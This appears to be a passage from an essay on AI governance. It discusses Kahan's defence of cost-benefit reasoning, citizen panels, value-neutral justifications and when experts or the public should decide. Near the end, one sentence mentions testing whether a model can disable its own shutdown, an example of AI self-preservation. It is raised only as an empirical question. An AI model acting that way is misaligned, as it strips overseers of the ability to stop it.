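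Kahan's *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) offers perhaps the best defence of Sunstein, arguing that technical reasoning helps people avoid cultural conflict. If regulators talk only about costs and benefits, the government can restrict an activity without declaring that one group's way of life is better than another's. This could help with AI, where some politicians already describe regulation as a fight against contemptible people. It could also fail, because the losing side may suspect that the technical language is a disguise.

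A false belief doesn't become a good basis for law because it expresses somebody's values, and this is a problem for Kahan's position. Policymakers can ask whether people would still want a policy if they accepted the facts. Suppose a parent wants schools to ban AI tutors because they harm learning, and good trials then show that the tutors help. If the parent would drop the demand, it rested on a mistake and the government had no reason to follow it. If the parent would still want a ban because children should learn from people, the demand expresses a value that deserves weight. If the only remaining motive is to hurt technology companies, that is a poor reason to deprive other people's children of help.

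Nobody can be certain what millions of people would want if they accepted the facts. A government could get some idea by having experts from both sides question each other in front of a panel of randomly chosen citizens, then asking the panel members what they would do. Kahan and colleagues also wanted procedures that would make regulation both rational and respectful of different cultures. The panel's conclusions would still depend on who chose the experts, so the opposing sides should choose them together.

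Kahan has also suggested justifying a policy in terms that appeal to several groups at once. One example is a French law that allowed abortion only in an "emergency" but let the woman decide whether there was one. The law recognized conservatives' values while giving women access to abortion. But a concession with no practical effect may win people's consent without respecting what they care about. An AI law that promised to put "humans first" but changed nothing would have the same problem.

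How much weight policymakers give to experts and to the public should also depend on the question. Testing, not public opinion, can show whether a model can disable its own shutdown. But whether an AI companion can be a real friend depends partly on what friendship is. In the podcast interviews, values accounted for a third of the root disagreements about relationships but only about a tenth of those about existential risk. Experts can report how companions affect loneliness, but they have no special authority on whether a society should welcome AI companions.
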